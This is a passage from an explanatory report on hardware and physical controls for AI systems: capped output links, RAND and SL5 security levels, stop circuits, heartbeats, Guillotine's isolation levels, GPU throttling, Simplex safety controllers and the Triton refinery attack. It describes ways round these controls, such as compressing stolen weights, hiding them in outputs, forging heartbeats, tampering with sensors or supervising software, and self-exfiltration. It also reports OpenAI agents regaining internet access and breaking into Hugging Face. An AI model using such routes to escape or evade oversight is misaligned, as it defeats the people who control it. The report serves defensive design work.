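A thief can compress the weights before sending them. Developers often store each weight as a 16-bit number, but a 4-bit version can still work fairly well and takes a quarter of the time to send. RAND therefore advised controllers to assume that the weights are at least ten times smaller than they appear.

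Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, argue that a thief could go further. Companies compress models so that they run quickly, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with more training. They claim that compression of 16 to 100 times is possible with little loss. For a one-terabyte model, this would change the times considerably:

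| Compression | At 1 Mbit/s | At 16 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93 days | 5.8 days |
| 4 times | 23 days | 1.4 days |
| 16 times | 5.8 days | 8.7 hours |
| 100 times | 22 hours | 1.4 hours |

The evidence for the lower end of this range comes from a small model with 1.5 billion parameters (weights). After compression to 1.15 bits per parameter and further training, its score on a general-knowledge test fell from 56.5% to 54.9%. The compressed model is about 14 times smaller than a 16-bit version, although Brown and colleagues call it 16 times smaller.

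A model with 7 billion parameters did worse, with its score falling from 70.5% to 48.5% at 1.52 bits per parameter, but it also received much less repair training. The largest claim, 160-fold compression of a model with 70 billion parameters, rests on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals. Nobody tested whether that model could still answer questions. Controllers should plan for substantial compression, but these results don't show that a thief could shrink a leading model by a factor of 100 and keep it useful.

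The kind of output also affects how quickly a model can be stolen. Brown and colleagues modelled a thief who compresses a model's 1.8 trillion parameters by a factor of 32 and hides them in the answers sent to 200,000 accounts, using a tenth of the bits. If each account receives ten pages of text a day, their formula gives about 188 days to extract the model, compared with 6,000 days without compression. If each account also receives one image a day, extracting the compressed copy takes less than four days. They therefore suggest separating the machines that hold the language model from those that produce images and sound, so that the language model's link can remain slow.

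The defender can compress the answers too. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* points out that ordinary text compresses much better than weights do. If compression reduced each token from 16 bits to 2, the service with 10,000 streams would need only 2 megabits per second, and sending the uncompressed terabyte would take 46 days. The cap would still hold if the AI system tampered with the compression program, because the hardware limits the number of bits sent, whatever they contain.

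The same work proposes a stricter arrangement in which the most capable model never sends full text. A weaker model outside the boundary sends it questions, receives answers a few bits long, and writes the reply to the user.

Capacity-limited links work best when combined with inspection of outgoing messages. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends that controllers match every outgoing message to an incoming request and check that the model would have produced that answer. It also reports that Anthropic already limits outgoing data.

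A capped link can still leak short secrets such as access keys, as can the slow channels between OpenAI's virtual machines. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a brief conversation can be enough to pass on some of the methods that improve AI systems. A cap low enough to stop that would also block ordinary answers.

### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report set out five security levels for model weights, based partly on interviews with about 30 experts. Each level describes the attackers a company should be able to resist and the protection it would need. The levels are cumulative, so a company at level 4 also has the measures from levels 1 to 3.

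| Level | Attackers the company can probably resist | Examples of protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and basic encryption |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights kept on servers and never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and dishonest employees | Restricted access to weights, such as limited output or an isolated network |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on the output rate |
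| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except when serving users |

At the time, RAND considered SL5 unachievable and expected companies to need help from national security agencies. It also said serving a model to users at that level would require more research.

The experts agreed on most of the lower levels but not the higher ones. Some thought SL3 would stop any attacker, while others believed that nothing could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about output limits, which some considered extremely useful and easy to tolerate, and others thought would fail and seriously harm legitimate work. Based on the arithmetic, both groups could be right about different systems, since the limits suit a model with few users much better than one with millions.

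The 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues gives a more specific design for SL5. The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, which consulted security staff from AI companies and government. The group wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. This first version focuses on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and new chips.

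The draft is far from a finished specification. It gives no figure for the output cap, because the right one depends on the size of the model and the attackers a company expects. It also leaves open whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, and whether suitable AI chips will be available in time.

RAND wrote its levels to address theft by humans. Thiergart and colleagues also consider an AI system that tries to copy itself out, which they treat as a form of insider threat. They expect many of the same defences to work against it, but the draft includes no measures specific to that case. An air gap and a capped link work the same way whether a person or an AI system is trying to send the data. Some other defences, such as background checks on staff, do not apply to an AI system.

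## Shutdown circuits and hardware throttling in data centres

A capped link gives staff time to notice a theft, but they then need a reliable way to stop the AI system. Cutting its power is the most direct method. Controllers can also disconnect the system while leaving it switched on, or slow its chips down.

### From decision to safe state

Stopping an AI system takes several steps, and the system keeps running if any of them fails. First, a person decides to stop the system or a sensor triggers the stop. A command then goes to an actuator (the part that physically acts, such as a relay), which puts the system into a safe state.

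In the data-centre example, when an operator sees the agent contacting strange addresses and presses the stop button, a relay cuts power to the agent's server. The relay has to sit between the server and its backup batteries, or the server will keep running on them.

A button wired straight to the relay needs no password, because the lock on the control-room door limits who can press it. When a command arrives over a network, the receiving circuit must authenticate the sender, or anyone on the network could shut the server down. The sender can sign each command and include a number that never repeats, so that nobody can reuse a recorded command. Preventing reuse matters most for the restart command, since a recorded copy could undo a stop.

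Signing a shutdown command doesn't help if the AI system can block it, so the command should travel over a line that avoids any equipment the system can reach. *Guillotine* proposes a computer with separate processor cores for the model and its supervisor. The administrators' console has its own wires to the supervising cores, and the model's cores have no connection to those wires.

### Energised to run, energised to stop

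Engineers can wire the stop relay so that it needs current to keep the server running (energise-to-run) or to cut the power (energise-to-stop). A broken control wire is not the only fault that affects the two designs differently:

| Fault | Energise-to-run | Energise-to-stop |
|---|---|---|
| The control wire breaks | The server stops | The server runs and the button does nothing |
| The control circuit loses its power supply | The server stops | The server runs and the button does nothing |
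| The control wire touches a live wire | The server runs and the button does nothing | The server stops |
| The switch contacts weld together | The server runs and the button does nothing | The server runs and the button does nothing |

An energise-to-run circuit is usually safer because broken wires and power failures are more common than the third fault. Neither design protects against welded contacts, so staff still have to test the switch or add a second one.

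The designs also differ in when people find out about a fault. In an energise-to-stop circuit, a broken control wire goes unnoticed until the next test. If the wire breaks once in ten years on average and the circuit is tested yearly, a break lasts about six months before anyone finds it, so the button does not work roughly 5% of the time. Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.4%.

In an energise-to-run circuit, a broken wire stops the server rather than disabling the button. A data centre with 10,000 of these circuits would have about 1,000 unwanted stops a year, or nearly three a day. Staff who deal with that many stops may start bypassing the circuit, which would be worse than a button that fails occasionally.

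### Heartbeats

A heartbeat is a message that one machine sends to another at regular intervals to show that it is working and in contact. It applies the energise-to-run principle to a data link, because the AI system may run only while the messages keep arriving. A timer restarts with each message and trips the stop circuit if too many are missed.

Let T be the interval between heartbeats, m the number of missed beats the timer allows, and s the time the switch takes to act. The longest the AI system can run after contact is lost is

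longest time = (m + 1) × T + s.

In the worst case, the link fails just after a beat arrives. The timer allows m missed beats and trips when the next one is also missed. With a beat every second, two missed beats allowed and a switch that takes half a second, the AI system can run for up to 3.5 seconds after the link fails. If the link fails just before a beat is due, the system runs for only 2.5 seconds. Any extra allowance for late messages adds to both figures.

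The harm the system can do in 3.5 seconds depends on its other connections. If its outgoing link still works, it can send about 440 kilobytes at one megabit per second, or about 44 gigabytes at 100 gigabits per second.

Allowing no missed beats would cut the longest time to 1.5 seconds but cause more false stops. If the network loses one beat in a thousand at random, the system would stop about 86 times a day. If two missed beats are allowed, the system would stop only after losing three in a row, which would happen about once in 32 years. Real networks tend to lose messages in clusters, as the tests of data diodes showed, so false stops would be more frequent than that.

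In *Guillotine*, the console and the supervising cores exchange heartbeats, and the computer goes offline if either side stops receiving them. Mickens and colleagues don't give the interval between heartbeats. They also have the console operate the switches, so a practical version would need switches that open by themselves if the console fails.

The AI system must not be able to produce the heartbeats itself, or it could keep the timer from tripping. Each heartbeat therefore needs a signature and a fresh number, like any other command. A genuine heartbeat shows only that the sending machine is working, since a program can keep sending them from an empty control room. An operator who wants proof of human supervision must have someone confirm their presence from time to time.

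### Guillotine's six levels

Power and network cables are not the only things a controller can take away. Mickens and colleagues define six isolation levels:

| Level | What happens to the AI system | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Standard | It runs under the normal restrictions | Not needed |
| 2. Probation | The console orders tighter limits on inputs or outputs, or more logging | Change the settings |
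| 3. Severed | It loses all its ports, but its cores stay on | Restore the ports |
| 4. Offline | All cores lose power, and switches disconnect the network and power cables | Reconnect the cables |
| 5. Decapitation | The same, but the mechanism damages the cables | Replace the cables by hand |
| 6. Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the cores, cooling and other equipment | Build a new installation |

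The third level is useful for an investigation because the supervising cores can still examine the model's memory and feed the model simulated inputs to see how it responds. Cutting the power erases most of that evidence, because ordinary working memory loses its contents within seconds or minutes. However, the third level depends on the supervising software to keep the ports closed.

Seven administrators control the isolation levels. At least five must agree to relax isolation, and a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that holds cryptographic keys, checks their votes. Only three have to agree to tighten it. An AI system that had deceived or bribed four administrators still could not get its restrictions lifted, and the other three could tighten them. However, any three administrators can also shut down a system that is working properly.

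The supervising software can raise the isolation level without a vote but can never lower it. This rule is strongest from the fourth level up, where the cables are physically disconnected. At the second and third levels, the software enforces the restrictions, so an AI system that took over the software could probably reopen the ports regardless of the level shown on the console.

As written, the voting rule requires three votes to unplug the computer and also three to burn it down. Requiring fewer votes to tighten restrictions than to loosen them makes sense for the first four levels, because five administrators can later reverse a mistake. The last two levels need a stricter rule, since a false alarm at the sixth would destroy the equipment and anything stored only there. Mickens and colleagues want inspectors to check in person that the destructive mechanisms work, but nobody can fully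 test one without using it.

### False alarms and unfinished business

Most automatic stops will be false alarms if real emergencies are rare. A detector that checks a million agent sessions a day and wrongly flags one in 100,000 would stop ten harmless sessions a day. If a real emergency occurred once a year, there would be about 3,650 false stops for each correct one.

The harm from a false stop depends on the work it interrupts. A training run that saves its progress every hour loses half an hour of work on average, or 5,000 GPU-hours on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. Stopping a service that other companies rely on can do much more harm. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world and says organisations need a plan for one. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* notes that when a company uses AI built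 into a vendor's software, it may be unclear which of them has the authority to stop it.

Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. The payment may still go through after the agent stops, so someone has to check whether it is pending or complete.

An AI agent's programs and its model often run on different machines, which gives controllers two places to intervene. According to Gulf News, August 2026 guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says emergency controls may have to cut the link between the programs and the model, as well as the agent's network access. Without its model, the agent can't plan anything new, although programs it has already started may continue.

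After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI similarly paused its frontier models on research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with a route to the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). This stopped the models even though the agents had gained control of software on other companies' computers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that took over a program hosted by the cloud company Modal and kept it as a base for later attacks. A power switch at OpenAI could not have removed anything left running on Modal's computers.

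If an AI system has copied its weights to another company's computers, neither measure will stop the copy. Jason Rebholz, co-founder of the security company Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal switch is nearly impossible to build today, and compared it to shutting down the internet globally. A stop circuit works only on the machines it is connected to, so it depends on other barriers to keep the weights on those machines.

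### Slowing a GPU while it runs

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) proposes circuits that slow a GPU by an adjustable amount. Controllers could slow the chip slightly on a weak suspicion, when a full stop would be drastic, and slow it more if the evidence grew stronger. The work, from Princeton University, uses simulations because no chip with these circuits exists.

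A GPU has many cores. Each core has a small, fast store called shared memory, and all the cores use a larger one, the L2 cache. Anything in neither store has to come from the GPU's main memory, which is slower. The design limits these two stores in four ways:

- Cache size: the L2 cache stores data in groups of 16 slots, and a circuit closes some of the slots to new data.
- Cache latency: a circuit holds each request for a set number of clock cycles before the cache handles it.
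- Cache bandwidth: a counter lets the cache send at most one reply in a set number of cycles.
- Shared-memory access: the memory has 32 sections that can each answer a request in the same cycle, and a circuit makes several sections take turns.

Ma and Forzani tested these limits in a cycle-by-cycle simulation of the NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU. The main tests used two matrix multiplications typical of language models, one from prefill, when the model processes the user's prompt, and one from decode, when it writes the answer. The table gives the loss of speed when each resource falls to an eighth of its normal level, or when latency rises eightfold. It also gives the number of flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit) that each limit would add to the chip.

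| Limit | Speed lost in prefill | Speed lost in decode | Added flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache size | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| Cache latency | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| Cache bandwidth | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Shared-memory access | 63% | 17% | None |

About 10,000 flip-flops is a negligible addition to a GPU. The flip-flop count for latency may be too low, though, because it allows for only one delayed request in each of the cache's 40 banks. Other requests would queue behind it, which would also reduce bandwidth, and that is hard to reconcile with the 3% loss in prefill. Delaying many requests at once would need more storage.

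The circuits change setting in one clock cycle, but the full effect takes longer. Speed settles within about 5,000 cycles after a cut to shared-memory access and 7,000 after a cut to cache bandwidth. A cut to cache size takes about 80,000 cycles because data in the closed slots stays usable until new data replaces it elsewhere. Ma and Forzani convert 80,000 cycles to about 50 milliseconds, but at the A100's 1,410 megahertz they take about 57 microseconds. A person takes far longer than either to decide, so both would be fast enough.

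### Why prefill and decode respond differently

During prefill, the model processes all the tokens of a prompt together. In the simulated case, each weight the chip fetches serves 4,096 tokens, so the cores have enough other arithmetic to do while they wait for data that a longer delay makes little difference. But the cores reuse data from the L2 cache, and if the cache is too small to hold it, they have to fetch it again from main memory.

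During decode, the model writes one token at a time for each user. The simulated chip serves 128 users at once, so it uses each weight for only 128 tokens before it needs the next one. The cores soon finish their calculations and have to wait, so every extra cycle of delay adds to the running time. They reuse little cached data, so shrinking the cache has almost no effect.

Controllers who used the wrong limit could fail to slow the activity they were targeting. With most of the cache closed, an agent would be slow to read a long file but could still write at about 97% of its normal speed. Controllers could also combine limits, but two that each halve the speed don't necessarily cut it to a quarter. Most pairs in the simulation had less effect than multiplying their separate slowdowns would suggest, because both slowed the same part of the work. In prefill, reducing the cache size and slowing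 main memory together had more effect than multiplying would suggest, because a smaller cache sends more requests to main memory.

Ma and Forzani estimated the effect on three complete models, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B, by adding up the times of their main operations, and found the same pattern. They also applied the limits to six programs unrelated to language models, including graphics and scientific software, most of which slowed much less than the language-model operations. By contrast, switching off some of the GPU's cores slowed nearly everything. The limits could therefore spare other customers on the same chip, though six programs are a small sample.

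### What slowing a model prevents

Cutting a model's speed by 80% makes its tasks take five times as long. An attack that needs ten minutes of computing would then take 50 minutes, which might give staff time to investigate before it succeeded. A slower model can also try fewer routes past a barrier in a day.

Throttling slows a model but doesn't remove any of its abilities. The model can still produce the same attack program as it could at full speed if it has enough time, and it needs very little time to send out a stolen access key. The limits also don't slow tools that run on an ordinary processor, so an agent could start a password-guessing program there and wait for the result.

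The limits have to cover every GPU the AI system can use. Five GPUs at a fifth of their normal speed can do about as much as one at full speed if the work divides easily, as it does when thousands of agents try different approaches.

An AI system might also rewrite its programs to need less of the restricted resource. Ma and Forzani think this would gain little because the programs they tested already adapt well to the hardware, but they did not have a model try it. Compressing the weights would reduce the amount of data the chip has to move and could recover some speed. They argue that a switch to a simpler model is the result they want, but the work on weight theft shows that a moderately compressed model can remain nearly as capable as the original.

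The study's larger omission is how anyone would know when to slow a chip. Ma and Forzani suggest either a circuit on the chip that recognises dangerous behaviour, which would require a much better understanding of how models work, or a signed command from a trusted authority. They assume that neither the AI system nor an attacker can alter the circuits on the chip. Whoever holds the signing key would still have to keep it safe, and an attacker who blocked the command would keep the chip running at full speed.

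### OpenAI's plans for automated shutdown

On July 8, 2026, agents in test runs at OpenAI regained access to the internet, but OpenAI did not begin stopping the runs until July 19. A faster shutdown switch would have made almost no difference, because the slow steps were detecting the problem and deciding to act.

In August, OpenAI described a new procedure in which simple detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light. For the most serious alerts, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An AI system could therefore keep running for an hour even if everyone met these targets. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about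 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

The rule for serious alerts is that the team should pause when in doubt, whereas in June the on-call team let a suspicious test continue. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company improved the monitor using lessons from that incident, which makes it easier to detect than a new one would be.

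OpenAI is also building tools to halt tests across the company by type of task or agent, and a system that automatically ends a test if the staff it pages do not answer within a short time. The second resembles an energise-to-run circuit, because the test stops if no one responds. The company says its end goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. It repeated the plan in a letter to two members of Congress in September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026).

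The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require developers of AI systems to keep the technical ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, from Ted Lieu's office. The bill was still in committee in early September, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). In the European Union, the Commission has been able since August 2 to order a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, but the company still needs a working mechanism to carry out the order.

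OpenAI has described its shutdown tools as software and has not mentioned relays or other physical switches. Its detectors are also trained from data, so they can miss an unfamiliar attack. Connecting them to a hardware switch would prevent an AI system that had taken over the servers from cancelling a stop that the detectors or staff had ordered, but it would not make the detectors better at recognising attacks. A separate manual button would still work if they missed one.

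## Independent safety controllers in robots, vehicles and plants

Cutting the power stops a server from doing harm, but a drone that loses power in flight falls, and a car on a motorway needs its brakes and steering until it stops. Machines like these need a second controller to replace or back up the stop circuit, one that can take over from the AI system and bring the machine to a safe state.

A safety controller is a simple, independent device that overrides another controller when a limit is reached. It does not need information about the AI system's goals. On a warehouse robot, for example, it might only measure the distance to the nearest obstacle and apply the brakes when that distance is too short.

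### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha of the University of Illinois described the best-known version of this arrangement, Simplex, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as a way to combine two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other. The advanced controller performs well but is too complicated to verify, so Simplex pairs it with a baseline controller that is simple enough to verify. A decision module normally lets the advanced controller run the machine and switches to the baseline when necessary.

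The baseline controller only has to maintain or restore safety, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains. For example, a delivery robot's advanced controller might find a route through a crowd, while its baseline controller just stops the robot.

The switch has to happen while the baseline controller can still help. A machine's state consists of quantities such as its position and speed. Let R be the set of states from which the baseline controller can always keep the machine safe. Many times a second, the decision module repeats three steps:

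1. It measures the current state, x, and reads the command that the advanced controller proposes.
2. It predicts x′, the state the machine would be in at the next check if it carried out the command.
3. If x′ is in R, it passes the command on. Otherwise, the baseline controller takes over.

If the machine is in R now and the command passes, the machine will still be in R at the next check. If the command fails, the baseline controller takes over while the machine is in R, and it can recover from any state there. By induction, a machine that starts in R never leaves it, whatever the advanced controller proposes. The argument therefore works for a neural network as well as for an ordinary program. It requires an accurate prediction, a correct estimate of R, and a decision module that finishes on time.

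In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains why the decision module checks the machine's state rather than whether the command is correct. Some answers are easy to check. If an unverified program sorts a list, a small verified program can confirm the order and fall back on a slower method if it is wrong. There may be no such check for a steering command, but the command is safe to carry out if the machine can still recover afterwards.

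According to Sha, engineers must verify that faults in the advanced controller cannot corrupt the baseline controller or the switching software, that the baseline controller always runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault the designers have planned for. He and his collaborators also worked on building the baseline controller into an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. Operating system faults could not affect the controller there.

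His main example from practice is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight-control software is complex and optimised for many conditions. The secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which by then had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle. It therefore can't use a manoeuvre that the secondary controller could not recover from, even if the normal controller could fly it safely.

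### When a robot has to brake

A robot is driving towards a wall at 2 m/s. Its safety controller takes 0.1 seconds to react, and its brakes slow it by 2 m/s every second. During the reaction time, it travels 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 m. It then takes one second to stop at an average speed of 1 m/s, which adds 1.0 m. The override must therefore trigger before the wall is 1.2 m away. For a speed v, reaction time t and deceleration a, the general formula is

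stopping distance = v × t + v² ÷ (2a).

The robot is in R as long as the distance to the obstacle is greater than this. A late sensor lengthens the first term and a worn brake lengthens the second. If the controller still triggers at 1.2 m, the robot hits the wall:

| Condition | Distance needed | Speed when it reaches the wall |
|---|---|---|
| As designed | 1.2 m | 0 |
| Sensor 0.2 s late | 1.6 m | 1.3 m/s |
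| Brake weakened to 1.5 m/s² | 1.53 m | 1.0 m/s |
| Both faults | 1.93 m | 1.5 m/s |
| No fault, but robot moving at 4 m/s | 4.4 m | 3.6 m/s |

The last row shows why many safety controllers limit speed as well as distance. Doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance, so if a robot needs the whole margin to stop from 2 m/s, it will have slowed only slightly by the end of that margin when braking from 4 m/s.

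Designers can also underestimate the reaction time. If the sensor takes ten measurements a second, an obstacle can come within range just after one measurement and go unnoticed for 0.1 seconds. If the designers counted only the time needed to process a measurement, they have to add 0.2 m to the trigger distance. The obstacle may be moving too. A person walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s covers 1.65 m in the 1.1 seconds the robot needs to stop, so the override would have to trigger at 2.85 m.

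A longer margin protects against all of these problems but makes the robot less useful. A robot that stops whenever anything is within three metres could not work in a busy warehouse. Engineers can keep the margin shorter if they test the brakes regularly, or measure the deceleration each time the robot stops, because they then know how well the brakes work.

### Neural networks on a rover and a pendulum

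*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of this arrangement on two real machines controlled by small neural networks. The first was a four-wheeled rover that had to drive about 20 metres along a corridor without hitting the walls.

A hypervisor divided the rover's computer into two virtual machines. The neural network ran in one, which also had the camera and an internet connection. The safety controller ran in the other, which had no internet access. Only the safety controller's machine was connected to the motors and the LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The network could only suggest a speed and a turning rate, and the safety controller decided what to send to the motors.

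The safety controller used three zones around the rover. An obstacle in the outer zone limited the speed to 1.5 m/s, and one in the middle zone limited it to 1 m/s. An obstacle in the inner zone stopped the rover, and a person had to confirm before the network could drive again. Nesti and colleagues set these speed limits by experiment because the wheels slipped on the corridor floor. They checked the front zones by driving the rover toward a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 m/s.

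When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, the safety controller ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds, the time between LiDAR measurements. In another test, a simulated attacker doubled the network's speed commands, raising the maximum from 1 m/s to 2 m/s. The rover swerved more and entered the outer zones several times, but the safety controller slowed it and it finished the course.

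The side zones gave less protection than the front zones. Nesti and colleagues made them small because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused constant false stops. They argued that this was safe because the network could not command more than 1 m/s. But that limit was in the untrusted part of the system, and the simulated attack removed it. The rover did not crash at 2 m/s, but one run is weak evidence that the side zones would be large enough at that speed.

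The second machine was a pendulum that the controller had to keep balanced upright. The state x consists of two angles and the speeds at which they change. Nesti and colleagues approximated the recoverable set with an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, described by a matrix P:

x<sup>T</sup>Px < 1.

The value on the left is close to 0 when the pendulum is nearly balanced and rises towards 1 as it approaches the edge of the ellipsoid. The safety monitor switched to the baseline controller at 1 and switched back only after the value fell below 0.1. Without this gap, the two controllers could have alternated rapidly. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the baseline controller brought it back to balance and the network then resumed control.

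The monitor checked the pendulum's current state, although the induction argument requires checking the predicted next state. In principle, one bad command could have moved the pendulum out of the recoverable set before the monitor reacted. Nesti and colleagues accepted this because computing time was limited and their ellipsoid was probably much smaller than the true recoverable set. They also varied the pendulum's simulated properties by 5% and found no state on the ellipsoid's edge from which the baseline controller failed.

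The pendulum needed a new command every four milliseconds, and sending the state to the neural network and receiving its answer took up to 3.98 milliseconds. If an answer arrived late, the monitor could treat the delay as a fault and switch to the baseline controller. Separation had little effect on the rover, which had 100 milliseconds for each cycle. More than 99% of messages between its two virtual machines made the round trip in ten microseconds or less.

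These tests give good evidence that a simple controller can catch a neural network's mistakes. They give much weaker evidence about an AI system that looks for a way around the controller. The networks were small and only steered, and the simulated attacker used a control the researchers had provided. Nobody attacked the hypervisor that separated the two virtual machines. On the rover, the safety controller ran on a reduced version of Linux, so its trusted computing base included much more than the three speed rules.

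A cautious baseline controller can also force the advanced one to give up control too often. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) pairs a high-performance, possibly learned, controller with a fallback for path-following robots. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) gives the robot several fallback controllers instead of one. The software estimates the recoverable set for the current conditions and chooses among the fallbacks, so the advanced controller can operate over a wider range. The robot stayed safe when the researchers introduced faults and when a network trained to imitate another controller was driving.

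The additional freedom makes the decision module more complicated. Stopping at a fixed distance requires one comparison, while the design by Jäger and colleagues must recalculate the boundary as the robot moves and switch safely between fallbacks, so engineers have more to verify in the part of the system that is supposed to be simple.

### Separate sensors, logic and actuators

Factories and chemical plants used independent safety controllers long before anyone considered letting an AI system run a plant. The main international standards are IEC 61508, which covers electrical and programmable safety systems in general, and IEC 61511, which applies it to refineries, chemical plants and similar sites. Under IEC 61511, the ordinary control system runs the plant, while a safety instrumented system shuts it down or takes another protective action if a dangerous condition develops.

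According to the 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, designers have to consider separating four parts of the safety system from the ordinary control system: the sensors, the devices that act on the plant (such as valves), the logic solver that makes the decision, and the wiring. Separation prevents faults in the control system from affecting the safety system and reduces the analysis needed to show that the safety system works.

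Suppose an AI system controls a pump that fills a tank with a flammable liquid. A safety controller should close a valve if the tank gets too full. Sharing any one part can defeat this protection:

| Shared part | Possible fault | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Level sensor | The reading sticks at half full | The AI system keeps pumping, and the safety controller receives no sign of danger |
| Logic solver | A bad software update makes it crash | Ordinary control and the override fail together |
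| Valve | It jams open | The safety controller orders it to close, but the tank keeps filling |
| Wiring or power supply | A cable breaks | Both controllers lose their readings or their control of the valve |

Engineers can reduce the harm from the last fault by using a valve that closes when it loses power, which works like an energise-to-run stop circuit. A jammed valve is harder to deal with because no controller can move it, so the obvious remedy is a second valve.

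A shared sensor is a particular problem if the AI system can influence its readings. An AI system that can recalibrate the level sensor, for example, could make a full tank look half empty. The safety controller might then never act, even though its own program and valve worked correctly. The rover's safety controller avoided this by reading the LiDAR itself and passing the distances to the neural network, which could not change them.

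Plants do not always fully separate their control and safety systems. The 61508 Association describes four types of design: air-gapped, interfaced, integrated and common. In an air-gapped design, which the association calls a "legacy concept", the two systems have separate networks, logic solvers and engineering workstations, often from different suppliers. The consultancy Kenexis says that safety functions often share a logic solver with other functions. It also says that a valve shared by several functions on a fired heater must meet the requirements of the most demanding one.

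Sharing equipment between the control and safety systems is attractive because separate equipment costs more, takes up space and needs its own maintenance. Operators also want to see the safety system's readings on their ordinary screens. A data diode, which passes data in only one direction, can send those readings, but many plants use two-way connections.

IEC 61511 lets designers credit an independent ordinary control system with reducing a risk by a factor of at most ten, as Kenexis explains in a podcast episode. Under this rule, designers could not give an AI system running a plant more credit just because it had performed well for years. Britain's safety regulator, HSE, expects control and safety functions to be independent where reasonable, even when the safety function is minor.

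### Triton reaches a safety system

In August 2017, attackers used malware called Triton against the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical refinery, according to MITRE's *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022). The plant had a safety system separate from its ordinary control system, in keeping with IEC 61511. But the safety controllers were computers that engineers could reprogram, and the attackers could reach them over a network.

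The controllers were Schneider Electric Triconex models with a physical key switch on the front panel. Engineers turn the key to "program" to load new software and to "run" for normal operation, when the controller should refuse such changes. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* cites a report by the security company Dragos that the key was in the program position during the attack. The safety system was also connected to the plant's operations network, contrary to recommended practice.

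The attack ended in a safe shutdown of the plant, according to Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?*. A more successful attack could have reprogrammed the controllers to ignore dangerous conditions. The plant would then have appeared normal until something else went wrong, and its last layer of protection would not have responded. Chemical Processing warns that attackers could target other manufacturers' safety systems in the same way.

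Schneider Electric advised its customers to remove the key when they were not changing the program and to isolate the safety network from the rest of the plant. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommended an alarm on operators' screens whenever the key was in the program position. It also advised cleaning any laptop that had been on another network before connecting it to the safety network.

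How much a key protects depends on what it does inside the controller. If it physically disconnects the circuit that writes to the program memory, it is a hardware barrier, and no message from the network can change the program while the key is in the run position. If the controller's firmware reads the key's position and then decides whether to accept a change, the protection is in software, and a flaw in that firmware could let a change through. Neither design protects the program if staff leave the key in the program position.

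The weakness would matter just as much if an AI system ran the plant, because an AI system working from that refinery's operations network would, like the human attackers, have had a connection to the safety controllers. A float switch that cuts power to a pump when the liquid rises too high is much harder to attack because it has no program and no network connection. It can only enforce one simple limit, though, and some hazards depend on several measurements at once.

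### Where the standards stand in 2026

IEC 61508 mainly addresses faults and mistakes, not deliberate attacks. According to IEC, the text of the standard's third edition requires designers to consider malicious action in the hazard and risk analysis but otherwise leaves security requirements to other standards. An engineer who followed IEC 61508 alone could therefore build a very reliable safety controller that is poorly protected against an AI system trying to change the controller's program.

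The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, is still in force. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third. Part 2 of the new edition adds requirements on common-cause failures, in which one event or flaw disables several supposedly independent protections. The IEC (2026) collection of the IEC 61511 series still contains the main part from 2016 with an amendment from 2017.

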